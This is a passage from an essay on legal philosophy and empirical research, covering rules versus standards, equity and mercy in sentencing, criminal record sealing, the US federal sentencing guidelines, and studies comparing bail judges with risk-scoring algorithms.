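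|---|---|---|
| 50 mph past a school as children leave | Illegal | Illegal |
| 28 mph past the same children, on ice | Legal | Illegal |
| 36 mph on an empty, dry road at dawn | Illegal | Probably legal |
| 36 mph with a badly bleeding passenger | Illegal | Depends on the judge |

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why the speed limit fails in the cases in the middle of the table. A rule relies on a generalisation about its purpose, in this case that driving above 30 is dangerous and driving below it is safe. The limit is over-inclusive because it catches the harmless driver at dawn, and under-inclusive because it misses the dangerous one on the ice.

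The town could tell its police to ignore the limit whenever doing so would serve safety better. Schauer points out that the limit would then be only a rule of thumb, and officers would again have to judge what is safe. A rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it when it gives the wrong result. If the limit is wrong for 80 drivers in 1,000, and officers using their own judgement would be wrong about 120, the town makes fewer mistakes by enforcing the limit. Following it is then a sensible response to officers' fallibility, not the rule-worship that Smart condemned. The argument is weaker when an officer can reliably recognise the harmless cases.

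The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because a court has to work out their content for each case, and drivers must guess what it will decide. If creating the rule costs *R* and creating the standard costs *S*, and applying them to one case costs *r* and *s*, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases *n* satisfies

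*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose speed limits would cost the town $200,000 in road studies and $50 per case, while the ban would cost $20,000 to draft and $500 per case. The limits become cheaper overall after 400 cases. Speeding is common, so a rule makes sense, but a standard may be better for a danger that arises twice in a decade. This leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could favour either the rule or the standard.

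Kaplow also observes that rules can be detailed. Speed limits can vary with ice and school hours, and a detailed enough rule could match the standard's result in every row of the table. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion come from a rule's simplicity, and computers make complicated rules easier to apply.

Drivers bear some of the burden when a law sets a standard instead of a numerical limit. Montana once required cars on its highways to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed in the daytime, with no numerical limit. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), a driver ticketed at 85 miles per hour challenged this law, and the state's supreme court struck it down as too vague. The officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Kant made a similar complaint about judging without definite terms, although in this case the person at risk was the driver.

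Automation can also change what a standard means. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, considers the test that American courts use for negligence, which asks how a reasonably prudent person would have acted. Supporters of automation may favour a formulaic reading, such as comparing the defendant with the average person, because it is easier to program. Under that reading, driving past a school at 40 miles per hour would be reasonable if most people did it. Sheppard expects better technology to make more faithful readings feasible in time. But a machine would still replace the jurors who now apply the test, which would remove a form of democratic participation.

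### Equitable and codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict a similar change across the courts. They distinguish equitable justice, meaning discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, an approach that favours standardisation over discretion. Their equitable justice is broader than Aristotle's equity because it includes any moral judgement that the law leaves to the judge. Codified justice is older than artificial intelligence, and their examples include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use to decide disability claims, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell.

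The prediction depends partly on cost, since individual hearings are more expensive than standard procedures. Re and Solow-Niederman also expect values to change. Because automated decisions are quick and seem impartial, people may come to expect speed and impartiality from courts and care less about discretion, which would make further automation easier to accept. Jotwell's reviewer compares this to video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored but only advises on penalties, where the referee's sense of fairness has traditionally mattered. The reviewer thinks that using video for penalties risks tilting those decisions towards codified justice too.

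The danger is that officials will stop using discretion they still formally have. McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm does not exercise discretion but can restrict the discretion that the legislature and the public expect officials to use. If Virginia's judges treated a score of 38 as decisive, Ruth would not get the hearing that the law still allows her.

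Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, lists what a legal system without human judges would lose, including equitable problem solving and the gradual development of the law. Losing that gradual development would also affect people who never ask for an exception. When a judge departs from a rule and explains why, lawmakers learn about a case they did not foresee and can change the rule. A system that never departs from its rules leaves no such record, so the same mistake can continue for years.

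The contrast between equitable and codified justice fits points-based forms better than it fits language models that can read a whole case file. Such models could make attention to individual cases much cheaper, which would weaken the economic argument for standardisation. Re and Solow-Niederman consider building equity into automated systems and dividing the work between machines and people, but find difficulties with each response. They think the most promising response is for governments to play a larger part in shaping the market for these systems, since a company selling quick and cheap decisions has little reason to pay for exceptions.

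## Mercy and forgiveness

A judge who shows Ruth mercy agrees that she deserves prison but gives her less than she deserves. Mercy is harder to defend than equity, which corrects a mistake, because the merciful judge seems to fall short of justice on purpose. Mercy is also strange to look for in a program, which can lower a sentence without caring about the person serving it.

### What counts as mercy

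The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that mercy "stops short of what could deservedly be imposed". In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) builds on this idea and treats mercy as the value that justifies punishing wrongdoers less than justice requires. The reason for the leniency must be charity, by which he means a concern to relieve the wrongdoer's own hardship. The table lists several reasons a court might give Ruth a lighter sentence, but only one meets this test.

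| The judge's reason for giving Ruth less | What it is |
|---|---|
| She stole in desperation, so she is less to blame than most thieves | Mitigation |
| The guideline's authors did not foresee a case like hers and would have wanted a lighter sentence | Equity |
| She deserves the full sentence, but it would be too cruel after what she has been through | Mercy |
| The prisons are full | Convenience |

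Mitigation and equity change the judge's view of what Ruth deserves, but mercy does not. Leniency for convenience is not mercy, because the reason for it has nothing to do with her. Tasioulas mentions officials who spared offenders to save the cost of a trial or to supply labour to distant colonies. Concern for Ruth's father may be a good reason for leniency, but keeping her out of prison so that he will not suffer is not mercy towards her. The judge is being merciful to her if the aim is to spare her the distress of leaving him.

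By this test, much of what the law calls mercy is really equity. For centuries English monarchs pardoned people who had killed by accident, because the law of murder did not distinguish them from deliberate killers. The legal scholar Adam Perry gives a modern example in *Mercy*. Sharanda Jones received a life sentence in 1999 for conspiracy to distribute cocaine, a non-violent first offence. In 2015 President Obama cut it to the 16 years she had served. He used a constitutional power that the US Supreme Court describes as merciful, but his reason was that punishments like hers did not fit the crime.

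### Anselm's paradox

The medieval theologian Anselm asked how God could be both perfectly just and perfectly merciful, since it seems unjust to give eternal life to someone who deserves eternal death. The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), a book he wrote with Jean Hampton, put the problem in terms that apply to any judge:

1. To be merciful is to temper justice, which means treating someone less harshly than justice requires.
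2. A merciful judge therefore sometimes departs from justice.
3. To depart from justice is to act unjustly.
4. Acting unjustly is a vice.
5. Mercy is therefore a vice, which Murphy called "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality".

An obvious response is that any good reason for mercy is also a requirement of justice, because a just court must notice every morally relevant difference between people. Mercy would then be only another name for doing justice carefully. Tasioulas replies that this expands justice to cover all of morality. If a thief is dying of cancer, the illness may well matter to what a court should do, but it does not change what he deserves for the theft.

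A second way out compares mercy to letting someone off a debt. A creditor has a right to the money but no duty to collect it, so a creditor who takes pity on a poor debtor does nothing unjust. The comparison works for the owner of the bicycle, who could decide not to claim compensation from Ruth. It works less well for the judge, who has a duty to impose a just sentence and cannot waive punishment as if it were a private debt. Murphy accepted this and held that judges cannot properly show mercy in their official role. According to Perry, Murphy was more open to mercy from heads of state, and the philosopher Peter Twambley argued that the state has a right to punish, not a duty, and that a head of state may waive this right on its behalf. If Twambley is right, it is not obvious why the state could not also let its judges waive the right.

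Tasioulas denies that departing from justice is necessarily vicious. He holds that justice is one of several values that bear on punishment, and that a judge may sometimes have good reason to put another value first. His argument relies on a communicative theory of punishment, in which the main purpose of punishment is to express society's condemnation of the offence. Desert determines how much condemnation an offence warrants, but for some offenders the full sentence would be needlessly harsh because of what has happened in their lives.

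The philosopher Philippa Foot would have objected that "unjust" expresses a final verdict, so calling a punishment unjust already means that nobody should impose it. Tasioulas answers that Foot said the same about "cruel". If a punishment can be just but somewhat cruel, the two words cannot both express final verdicts. This shows that justice and mercy can conflict, but not how often mercy should take priority.

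Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, denies that merciful treatment has to be less than a person deserves. One of his examples is a soldier who holds a sword to a defeated enemy's throat and then lets him go out of compassion. This seems merciful even if the enemy was forced to fight and did nothing to deserve death. On Markosian's account, one person is merciful to another when three things are true:

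1. The person chooses the less harmful of two available acts.
2. Compassion for the other person is the motive for choosing it.
3. Both acts are permissible by the standard that is relevant in the context.

In court, the standard for mercy is usually the law. If the law allows five to ten years for a theft and a compassionate judge gives five, the sentence is merciful because the judge could have given ten. Five years may also be exactly what the thief deserves, so a sentence can be both just and merciful. If the judge gave three years, below the legal minimum, a committee of lawyers should not call it mercy, though people judging it by moral standards might.

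This flexibility also explains why philosophers disagree sharply about examples. George Rainbolt describes a Nazi doctor who tortures children and spares one of them out of compassion. Rainbolt thinks this is clearly mercy, because torturing the child would have been normal for that doctor. Markosian thinks it is clearly not mercy, because torturing the child was never morally permissible. He admits that he has no complete theory of how context determines the relevant standard.

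Markosian's account resolves the paradox as a puzzle about what "mercy" means. If a judge is convinced that a thief deserves ten years and gives him five, Markosian can call this merciful because the law allowed both sentences. But Murphy can still ask why the judge was entitled to give the thief less than he deserved. Defending the judge requires something like Tasioulas's answer.

### Four grounds for mercy

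Tasioulas draws four grounds for mercy from legal practice. The first is a terrible upbringing, such as extreme poverty or abuse, which made it hard for the offender to develop a decent character. The second is a situation that put unusual pressure on someone who generally obeys the law. The third is a grave misfortune that would make the punishment much crueller than usual. His example is a father who illegally fails to fit smoke alarms and then loses his whole family in a fire they might have survived with alarms. The fourth is deep repentance, shown by a reformed character and efforts to make amends.

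Ruth might qualify on two of these grounds, since she stole just after losing her home and has since repented. The philosopher Antony Duff, who also sees punishment as communication, would dispute the second ground. According to Tasioulas, Duff thinks repentance can only make the offence itself less serious. Tasioulas agrees that it sometimes does, for instance when offenders turn themselves in at once, but thinks a change of character over the following years is a separate reason for compassion.

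These grounds do not cover everything that might move a judge. *Mercy in Context* discusses a murderer facing a 50-year sentence who once won a medal for bravery in the army. Her courage has no bearing on the crime and is not a hardship, so leniency for it would be closer to a reward. The essay also adapts an example of Duff's in which Fred learns that George, his friend and business partner, has been embezzling from their firm. Fred goes to confront George and finds him in tears because George's husband has just died. Most people would forget about the money, at least for that day. But if the state prosecuted George, his loss would be legally irrelevant, and he could only beg for mercy.

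Tasioulas's main test case is a woman who kills her partner in his sleep after years of terrible violence. She may have been mentally ill and not fully responsible, or she may have an excuse such as provocation. Even without an excuse, she is less to blame than someone who kills for money. Suppose the court takes all this into account and concludes that she still deserves eight years. Tasioulas thinks the judge should then ask whether to impose all eight years on a basically decent person who gave way under pressure that nobody should have to face.

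The same history of abuse counts twice, and a sceptic may suspect that the judge has not finished assessing how much the defendant is to blame. Tasioulas's best evidence against this suspicion is that people sometimes think a person who has done serious wrong should receive almost no punishment. Mitigation cannot easily explain this, because every culpable killing deserves a substantial penalty. In *Duffy*, an English case of 1949, the court rejected an abused woman's plea of provocation, but the jury recommended mercy. She escaped execution and left prison within three years.

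The sceptic can answer that the jurors thought her much less guilty than she was in law, and the verdict is consistent with this. Even so, the distinction is useful in practice because it allows a court to be lenient without declaring the woman mentally ill when she was not, or widening the definition of provocation for every later defendant.

### The objection from equality

Ross Harrison argued in *The Equality of Mercy* (1992) that mercy violates the principle of treating like cases alike. If one offender receives mercy and another in the same circumstances does not, the second has no explanation for the difference. Harrison thought that private people may be capricious with their own claims, but that a state must be able to justify the content of its decisions.

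The legal scholar Dan Markel made a similar case in *Against Mercy* (2004), which Carissa Hessick discusses at length in *Equality and Justice*. Markel believed that a liberal democracy owes everyone equal liberty under law. He argued that when a judge is lenient for a reason connected to the crime or to the offender's choice to commit it, the leniency is part of justice and nobody needs to call it mercy, and that leniency without such a reason is arbitrary.

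The dilemma depends on the assumption that only facts about the crime can be good reasons for leniency. The father who lost his family in the fire is a counterexample. His loss does not make his offence less serious, but it is still a non-arbitrary reason to spare him. A judge can state that reason and apply it to other bereaved parents, which is all that Hare's thesis of universalisability requires. Tasioulas makes the same point against Harrison, whose objection that mercy has no grounds is circular because he treats mercy as leniency without grounds.

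A judge might accept that there are grounds for mercy and still think that acting on them is optional. The philosopher Claudia Card thought it hard to see an act as merciful if the person had to do it. But optional mercy would bring the inequality back, because one judge could show mercy where another declined to. Tasioulas argues that mercy is normally a duty for a judge, because the judge already has a duty to impose the just sentence and only another duty could justify setting that one aside. A judge who owes mercy to one offender then owes it to every relevantly similar offender, and most of the objection disappears.

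Judge Richard Posner has objected that lighter sentences lead to more crime and so to more victims. Tasioulas answers that the facts are uncertain, and that the objection applies only if punishment is justified by its consequences. His second answer seems too quick. Someone who weighs compassion for the offender against what the offender deserves will find it hard to explain why concern for future victims should not be weighed too. But the objection has little force in the father's case, because sparing him is unlikely to encourage anyone to commit a crime.

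Tasioulas thinks that offenders have a right to present a case for mercy, but not a right to mercy itself. A merciful judge takes a risk, because offenders have strong reasons to fake remorse or exaggerate a terrible childhood. The judge should sometimes take that risk, but the offender cannot demand it. A court that sentenced people from a form with five entries would violate the right to present a case even if every sentence were correct, because Ruth could not mention her home or her father to anyone who could act on the information.

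Hessick's reply to Markel concerns judicial discretion in general. She points out that sentencing depends on many facts that rarely recur in the same combination, and that lawyers usually prefer a standard to a rule in such situations. Any set of guidelines will omit some relevant differences between offenders. If two people deserve 12 and 36 months and a guideline gives both 24, the sentences are uniform but both are wrong. Markel was a retributivist, someone who thinks punishment should match what the offender deserves, and Hessick argues that a retributivist should care more about proportion than uniformity. She adds that courts already decide questions of guilt by asking whether someone acted reasonably, and that nobody regards this as like tossing a coin.

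She agrees with Markel that many American courts have gone wrong by not requiring judges to explain their sentences and by not allowing proper appeals. In countries such as Australia and New Zealand, appeal courts have gradually worked out which factors a judge may consider. Sentences there still vary from judge to judge, but less than they otherwise would.

Hessick answers Markel's attack on discretion more fully than his attack on mercy. Markel could accept everything she says about proportion and reply that a judge who finds the proportionate sentence is doing justice rather than showing mercy. Her argument applies to mercy only when combined with her further view that judges should reduce a sentence whenever any recognised theory of punishment supports doing so.

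### When the outcome depends on the judge

The objection still applies where both answers are reasonable. Tasioulas accepts that the reasons for the deserved sentence and the reasons for mercy are sometimes too different in kind for either to outweigh the other. A judge may then properly choose either, so there is no duty of mercy and the result depends on the judge's character. A defendant may go to prison knowing that a more compassionate judge would have spared him.

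This defendant's complaint is that something as important as his liberty depended on a judge's temperament. He received no more punishment than he deserved, and he would have received the same in a system without mercy. Denying mercy to defendants next door would not help him either. These points partly answer him, but they don't address his complaint about temperament. The audit of 208 federal judges suggests that such differences can be large, since some judges were consistently much harsher than others.

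Tasioulas suggests that the law could adopt rules for these evenly balanced cases, and that different countries might reasonably adopt different ones. He worries that judges would sometimes have to act against their own moral character. This burden is real, but it lasts an afternoon, and without such rules a defendant may suffer the effects of unequal treatment for years. An appeal court could also show the second defendant the same mercy as the first, which would remove the inequality without making anyone's sentence harsher.

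An unreviewable power to pardon is much more vulnerable to the objection. A US president may grant or refuse a pardon for any reason or none, and Perry quotes a federal court's view that a governor with the same power may toss petitions away after a glance. Neither has to explain a decision, so nobody can check whether similar prisoners received similar answers for good reasons.

### Can a system be merciful?

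Whether a system can be merciful depends on whether we mean its results or its motives. Suppose a prison service releases every prisoner whom two doctors expect to die within six months. The outcome is merciful, since these prisoners suffer less than their sentences require and the rule exists to relieve them. But the clerk who applies the rule may feel nothing, and a program could do the clerk's job.

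*When Mercy Discriminates* gives a reason to prefer such rules, reporting that clemency and compassionate release based on broad eligibility categories have in some cases produced leniency without racial disparities. A category rule takes less account of the individual than a wise judge would, but it also leaves less room for an official's personal sympathies. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* proposes a law that leaves more to the judge, who would start from the deserved sentence and could depart from it if there is a case for mercy, as far as public safety allows. The law would ensure that the judge considers mercy without dictating the result.

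*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) examines how far a program could show mercy. It distinguishes two kinds. The first reduces to a calculation about proportion, such as an allowance for a prisoner who will suffer unusually in custody. The second, "pure" mercy, departs from justice and is hard to predict. Programmers could write explicit rules for the first kind, but for the second they would mainly have to rely on a program that learns from examples.

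A program that learned from thousands of merciful decisions would in effect combine the temperaments of many judges and apply the result to everybody. This would help defendants who would otherwise have drawn a stern judge, because they would face the same standard as everyone else. The program would also learn the judges' shared prejudices about who deserves pity. And it would have few examples to draw on when a defendant raised new grounds for mercy, which is when the defendant may most need someone to listen.

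If Markosian is right that mercy requires compassion, a program that feels none cannot be merciful, however lenient its sentences are. Perry doubts that compassion is necessary. When Calais surrendered after a siege that began in 1346, King Edward III of England spared six of its leading citizens because his wife begged him to. He seems to have cared about her and not about them, but Perry thinks this was still mercy because the king meant to benefit them. Instead of compassion, Perry proposes that the recipient must be at the giver's mercy, meaning that nobody else can effectively check what the giver does, and that the giver must start out inclined to be harsh and then change their mind.

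On this analysis, even a lenient judge is rarely merciful, because appeal courts constrain the sentence. Most pardons only come close to mercy, because the president seldom previously wanted the particular prisoner to suffer. A sentencing program is further from mercy. It could be designed to calculate a deserved sentence of 36 months and then reduce it to 20, but the reduction would not involve overcoming anger. Nobody is at the program's mercy, either, if courts can review its output.

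Few people should regret that machines do not meet Perry's conditions, because a machine that did would hold unchecked power over people and would begin by wanting to hurt them. The historian Douglas Hay argued that the eighteenth-century English ruling class relied on this sort of power, frightening the poor with a long list of capital offences and then winning their deference by pardoning some of the condemned. Perry notes that people who need a pardon have to humble themselves before those who can grant one. Dying prisoners who qualify for release under a published rule do not have to do this.

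Mercy still lacks something when no person is involved. Tasioulas describes the merciful judge as acting partly from hope that people can change and from trust in what they say. A program can take the same risk on Ruth, but no one in the courtroom will have trusted her. The compassion may instead come from legislators who wrote a lenient rule because they cared about prisoners they would never meet. The program then carries out other people's mercy. That is probably the most a system can do, and it would be enough for many prisoners.

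### Who can forgive

A wronged person forgives by giving up resentment or a claim. As Perry points out, this can take place entirely in the mind, whereas mercy concerns how one person treats another. Only the person who suffered a wrong can forgive it, but a third party can show mercy. The owner of the bicycle may forgive Ruth even if she goes to prison, and a court may spare her even if the owner is still angry.

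Some legal systems give the victim power over the punishment. In Tehran in 2004, Majid Movahedi threw acid in the face of Ameneh Bahrami, who had refused to marry him, and she lost both eyes. She asked the court to have him blinded, as Iranian law allowed, and the judge agreed. In 2011, at a Tehran hospital, she used her legal right to stop the punishment moments before her brother was to drip acid into Movahedi's eyes. Perry calls this an extraordinary act of mercy, although one of the reasons she gave was that the whole world seemed to be watching. She gave up a claim against Movahedi, but her reported reasons do not show whether she also gave up her resentment, which nobody else could have done for her. If justice always worked this way, people who committed the same crime could receive different punishments because their victims had different temperaments.

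A court has no standing to forgive Ruth, since she did not steal from the court. When the state is the victim, as in tax fraud, it can cancel what the offender owes, much as a bank is said to forgive a loan. But forgiveness involves more than cancelling a debt. In ordinary criminal cases, an institution can pardon, which lifts some or all of the punishment, or it can forget, meaning it stops using the record of what the person did.

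Forgiving is different from forgetting, because someone who forgives still remembers the wrong and still thinks it was wrong. If somebody deletes Ruth's earlier conviction from a program's data, the program has one fewer fact to use, but this is not a change of attitude towards her.

### Sealing old records

Many American states let people have the records of old convictions sealed, which hides the records from most employers and landlords. Some states call this expungement, although the record usually survives. In Michigan, for example, a judge who sentences someone for a new crime may still see the old conviction.

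Sealing a criminal record is a good test of how much a system should forget, because it deliberately withholds information that may still predict behaviour. Ruth's earlier conviction and incarceration supply 9 of her 38 points on Virginia's form. Without them she would score 29, and the form would recommend an alternative to prison. In optimisation terms, withholding the record is a loss, because a decider who uses an extra fact correctly can never do worse on average. The size of the loss depends on how well an old record still predicts behaviour.

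In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura followed about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For each later year, they calculated the chance of a new arrest among people who had had none since the first. This chance started high and fell steadily. For people first arrested at 18, it dropped to the arrest rate of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years if the first arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary.

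The general population includes people with records, so someone who reaches this point may still be a slightly higher risk than someone who has never been arrested. The study also covered only first arrests, so it is weaker evidence about people with several convictions. But it shows that a record loses much of its predictive value within a decade. None of the five entries on Virginia's form records how long ago a conviction was.

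A fact can also predict behaviour without being useful. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whose risk of offending is above 5%, and that the risk is 10% for applicants convicted last year, 4% for those convicted ten years ago and 3% for those never convicted. The old conviction predicts a higher risk, but the employer would hire the applicant whether or not they knew about it, so the employer loses nothing if it is hidden.

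An optimiser could reply that the law should leave old records visible and let programs give them less weight as they age. This would be a good solution if everyone who saw a record weighed it correctly, but many employers and landlords turn away anyone who has one. Realistically, they will give an old record either too much weight or, if the law hides it from them, none.

The best-known study of how sealing affects people, J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr's *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), compared people in Michigan whose convictions the state had expunged with similar people whose records remained public. Within a year, the first group's wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier trend predicted, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with very little work found more. Only 4.2% of the first group were convicted of a new crime within five years.

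The people who obtained expungements had applied and persuaded a judge, so they were probably more determined than most people with convictions and less likely to reoffend. Their results may not hold for everybody else. Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Applicants had to know about the law, complete the paperwork and attend a hearing, and none of these steps measures whether someone deserves a second chance.

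Under "clean slate" laws, a computer program searches a state's criminal records and seals those that meet the conditions, so people do not have to apply. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018, and about a dozen states had one by the end of 2023. Michigan's automatic system expunged convictions for more than a million people when it began in April 2023. It covers up to four misdemeanours after seven years and up to two felonies after ten, and excludes many serious crimes. Granting leniency by rule reaches far more people than any court could case by case, and it treats people who cannot afford a lawyer the same as those who can.

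The effects on employment have been disappointing so far. Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied laws that remove existing records, including Pennsylvania's, and found no improvement in employment on average. The exception was work through gig platforms, which often check records automatically and never meet the applicant. Years of rejection may already have left people with gaps in their work history that sealing could not fill. People may also not apply for jobs that are now open to them because they don't know the state has sealed their record. The contrast with the 22% rise in Michigan suggests that much of the benefit there went to people who were ready to use a clean record. This weakens the economic argument for automatic sealing, but it matters less to someone who thinks a punishment should eventually end whether or not the person's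 wages rise.

Hiding a fact can also lead people to guess at it. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped application forms from asking about convictions. Among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Some employers had apparently begun to assume that Black applicants had records. A program could make a similar substitution without anyone intending it. If its data include a two-year gap in employment that matches a prison term, it may infer much of what the court sealed.

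## Courts: risk scores, sentencing guidelines and judges who depart from them

The arguments for equity and mercy depend on judges often having a good reason when they depart from a rule. American courts have tested this for decades. Congress took away much of federal judges' sentencing discretion in the 1980s, the Supreme Court restored most of it in 2005, and many courts now give judges risk scores that they are free to ignore.

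### Frankel's complaint and the federal guidelines

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, wrote in *Criminal Sentences* (1973) that judges' almost unchecked power over sentences was "terrifying and intolerable". Federal statutes often set only a maximum, and each judge chose a sentence below it based on their own view of the purpose of punishment. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) cites a 1974 study in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another.

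The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would reduce differences between sentences for similar cases. The guidelines took effect in 1987 as a table with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. The judge adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the amount stolen, then reads off a range in months. Level 20 gives 33 to 41 months for somebody with little or no record, and 70 to 87 months for somebody in the highest category. Until 2005, judges had to stay within the range unless the case had an important feature that the Commission had not adequately considered.

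That exception resembles Aristotle's equity, because it covers cases that the rule's drafters did not foresee. But the Commission narrowed it by considering many features in advance and discouraging judges from using them. The Commission wrote in its manual that family responsibilities were "not ordinarily relevant" to a departure. A federal judge who wanted to spare Ruth for her father's sake would have had to show that her situation was out of the ordinary.

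The guidelines made judges' sentences modestly more alike. According to Yang, a study of 25 cities found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. These figures imply that the average sentence also rose, from roughly 29 months to 35. A second study found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% some years after. Both percentages are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes.

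### What uniformity cost

According to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, no American guidelines restricted judges more than the federal ones, which gave nearly all the weight to the severity of the crime and the offender's record. Critics complained almost at once that the federal guidelines promoted uniformity at the expense of fairness in individual cases. Alschuler, in *Disparity*, argues that they probably increased disparity, since even as written they often failed to treat like offenders alike. This is compatible with the finding that judges became more alike, because two judges can agree on a sentence that is far too long. Alschuler also thinks that which judge an offender drew mattered at least as much as before, which is harder to reconcile with the studies that measured it.

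The rule for cocaine shows that consistent sentences can still be disproportionate. The guidelines treated one gram of crack as equivalent to 100 grams of powder, a ratio that the Commission later criticised. Derrick Kimbrough, who pleaded guilty to dealing in both forms, faced a range of 228 to 270 months. If all his cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. Judges who followed the guidelines would have given similar sentences in cases like his, but those sentences would all have been about a decade longer than for powder alone.

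### Booker and the return of discretion

The Supreme Court ended the mandatory system in *United States v. Booker* (2005). On the facts the jury found, the guidelines allowed a sentence of at most 21 years and 10 months for Freddie Booker. The judge then decided that he had probably dealt in much more crack than the jury had heard about, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that raising a mandatory range in this way violated the right to a jury trial, a ground that had little to do with proportion. It could have required juries to find all such facts, but it made the guidelines advisory instead.

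Two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy for several months as a student, then left the conspiracy, finished his degree and found work as a carpenter before prosecutors charged him. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. In *Gall v. United States*, the Court upheld the sentence and told appeal courts not to presume that a sentence outside the recommended range is unreasonable. In *Kimbrough v. United States*, it allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policies, including its policy on crack cocaine.

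Gall's sentence makes a good case for discretion, but the overall figures are less favorable. The published version of the study, Yang (2014), links almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and finds that disparities between judges doubled after *Booker*. Many courthouses assign cases at random, so judges in the same building should see similar defendants on average. According to the 2013 draft, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions.

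The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found the same trend within 30 cities. The average gap between the harshest and most lenient judges in a city grew by about half over the 13 years after *Booker*, although the growth slowed after 2011. Starr (2024), in *Did Booker Increase Disparity*, calls the evidence that *Booker* was the cause unpersuasive. A comparison of sentences before and after a decision also reflects anything else that changed in those years, such as what prosecutors chose to charge.

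Prosecutors can restore or remove a judge's discretion through their choice of charges, because some charges carry a minimum sentence that binds the judge whatever the guidelines recommend. Yang finds that prosecutors seem to decide whether to bring these charges based partly on which judge has the case. Taking discretion away from judges may therefore move some of it to prosecutors, who do not have to explain their choices in open court.

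The differences between judges' averages are hard to defend as contextual judgement, since random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. But an increase in those differences does not show that sentences became worse. In the earlier example, two offenders deserve 12 and 36 months but both get 24 under a guideline. If the guideline became advisory, one judge might give them 12 and 30 months and another 15 and 39. The judges' averages, previously identical, would then differ by six months, but no sentence would be wrong by more than six months, whereas each was wrong by 12 before. Studies of disparity do not measure what offenders deserved, so they cannot show whether federal sentencing changed in this way.

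In a 2010 survey that Yang reports, 75% of federal judges said that the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory ones. This is weak evidence that the judges are right, because people rarely support reducing their own powers.

The guidelines have since moved further towards discretion. Judges used to calculate the range, consider the manual's grounds for departure, and then weigh the broader factors that Congress set out by statute. An amendment that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed the second step. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had increasingly relied on the statutory factors, which cover a wider range of information about the defendant. National Law Review (2025) describes the change as bringing the manual into line with practice, since most sentences outside the range already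 rested on those factors.

### Testing bail judges against an algorithm

Sentences serve several purposes, which makes it difficult to say when a judge has made a mistake. Bail decisions are simpler because the main question is whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a crime.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on past arrests in New York City and simulated the results of letting it decide whom to jail. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. These results greatly encouraged the use of algorithms in courts. But the simulation replaced the judges, and in practice judges nearly always see the algorithm's advice and then decide for themselves.

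In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what judges add when they make the final decision. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for those who scored 6. Judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

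To judge these overrides, the researchers needed to know what would have happened if the judges had followed the algorithm. Nobody can observe this directly. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge detained, he had no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside, so his record shows no misconduct whatever he would have done. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in four steps:

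1. The rota made it close to random which judge a defendant faced within a shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, although some released many more of them than others.
2. For all defendants at or below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of how many would have misbehaved if everyone in the group had gone home.
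3. They repeated this for a series of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step matters because judges may override an algorithm simply because they prefer to release more or fewer people. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but used a different cutoff for release would perform the same as the algorithm, so only a difference in ranking could make a judge do better or worse.

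About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

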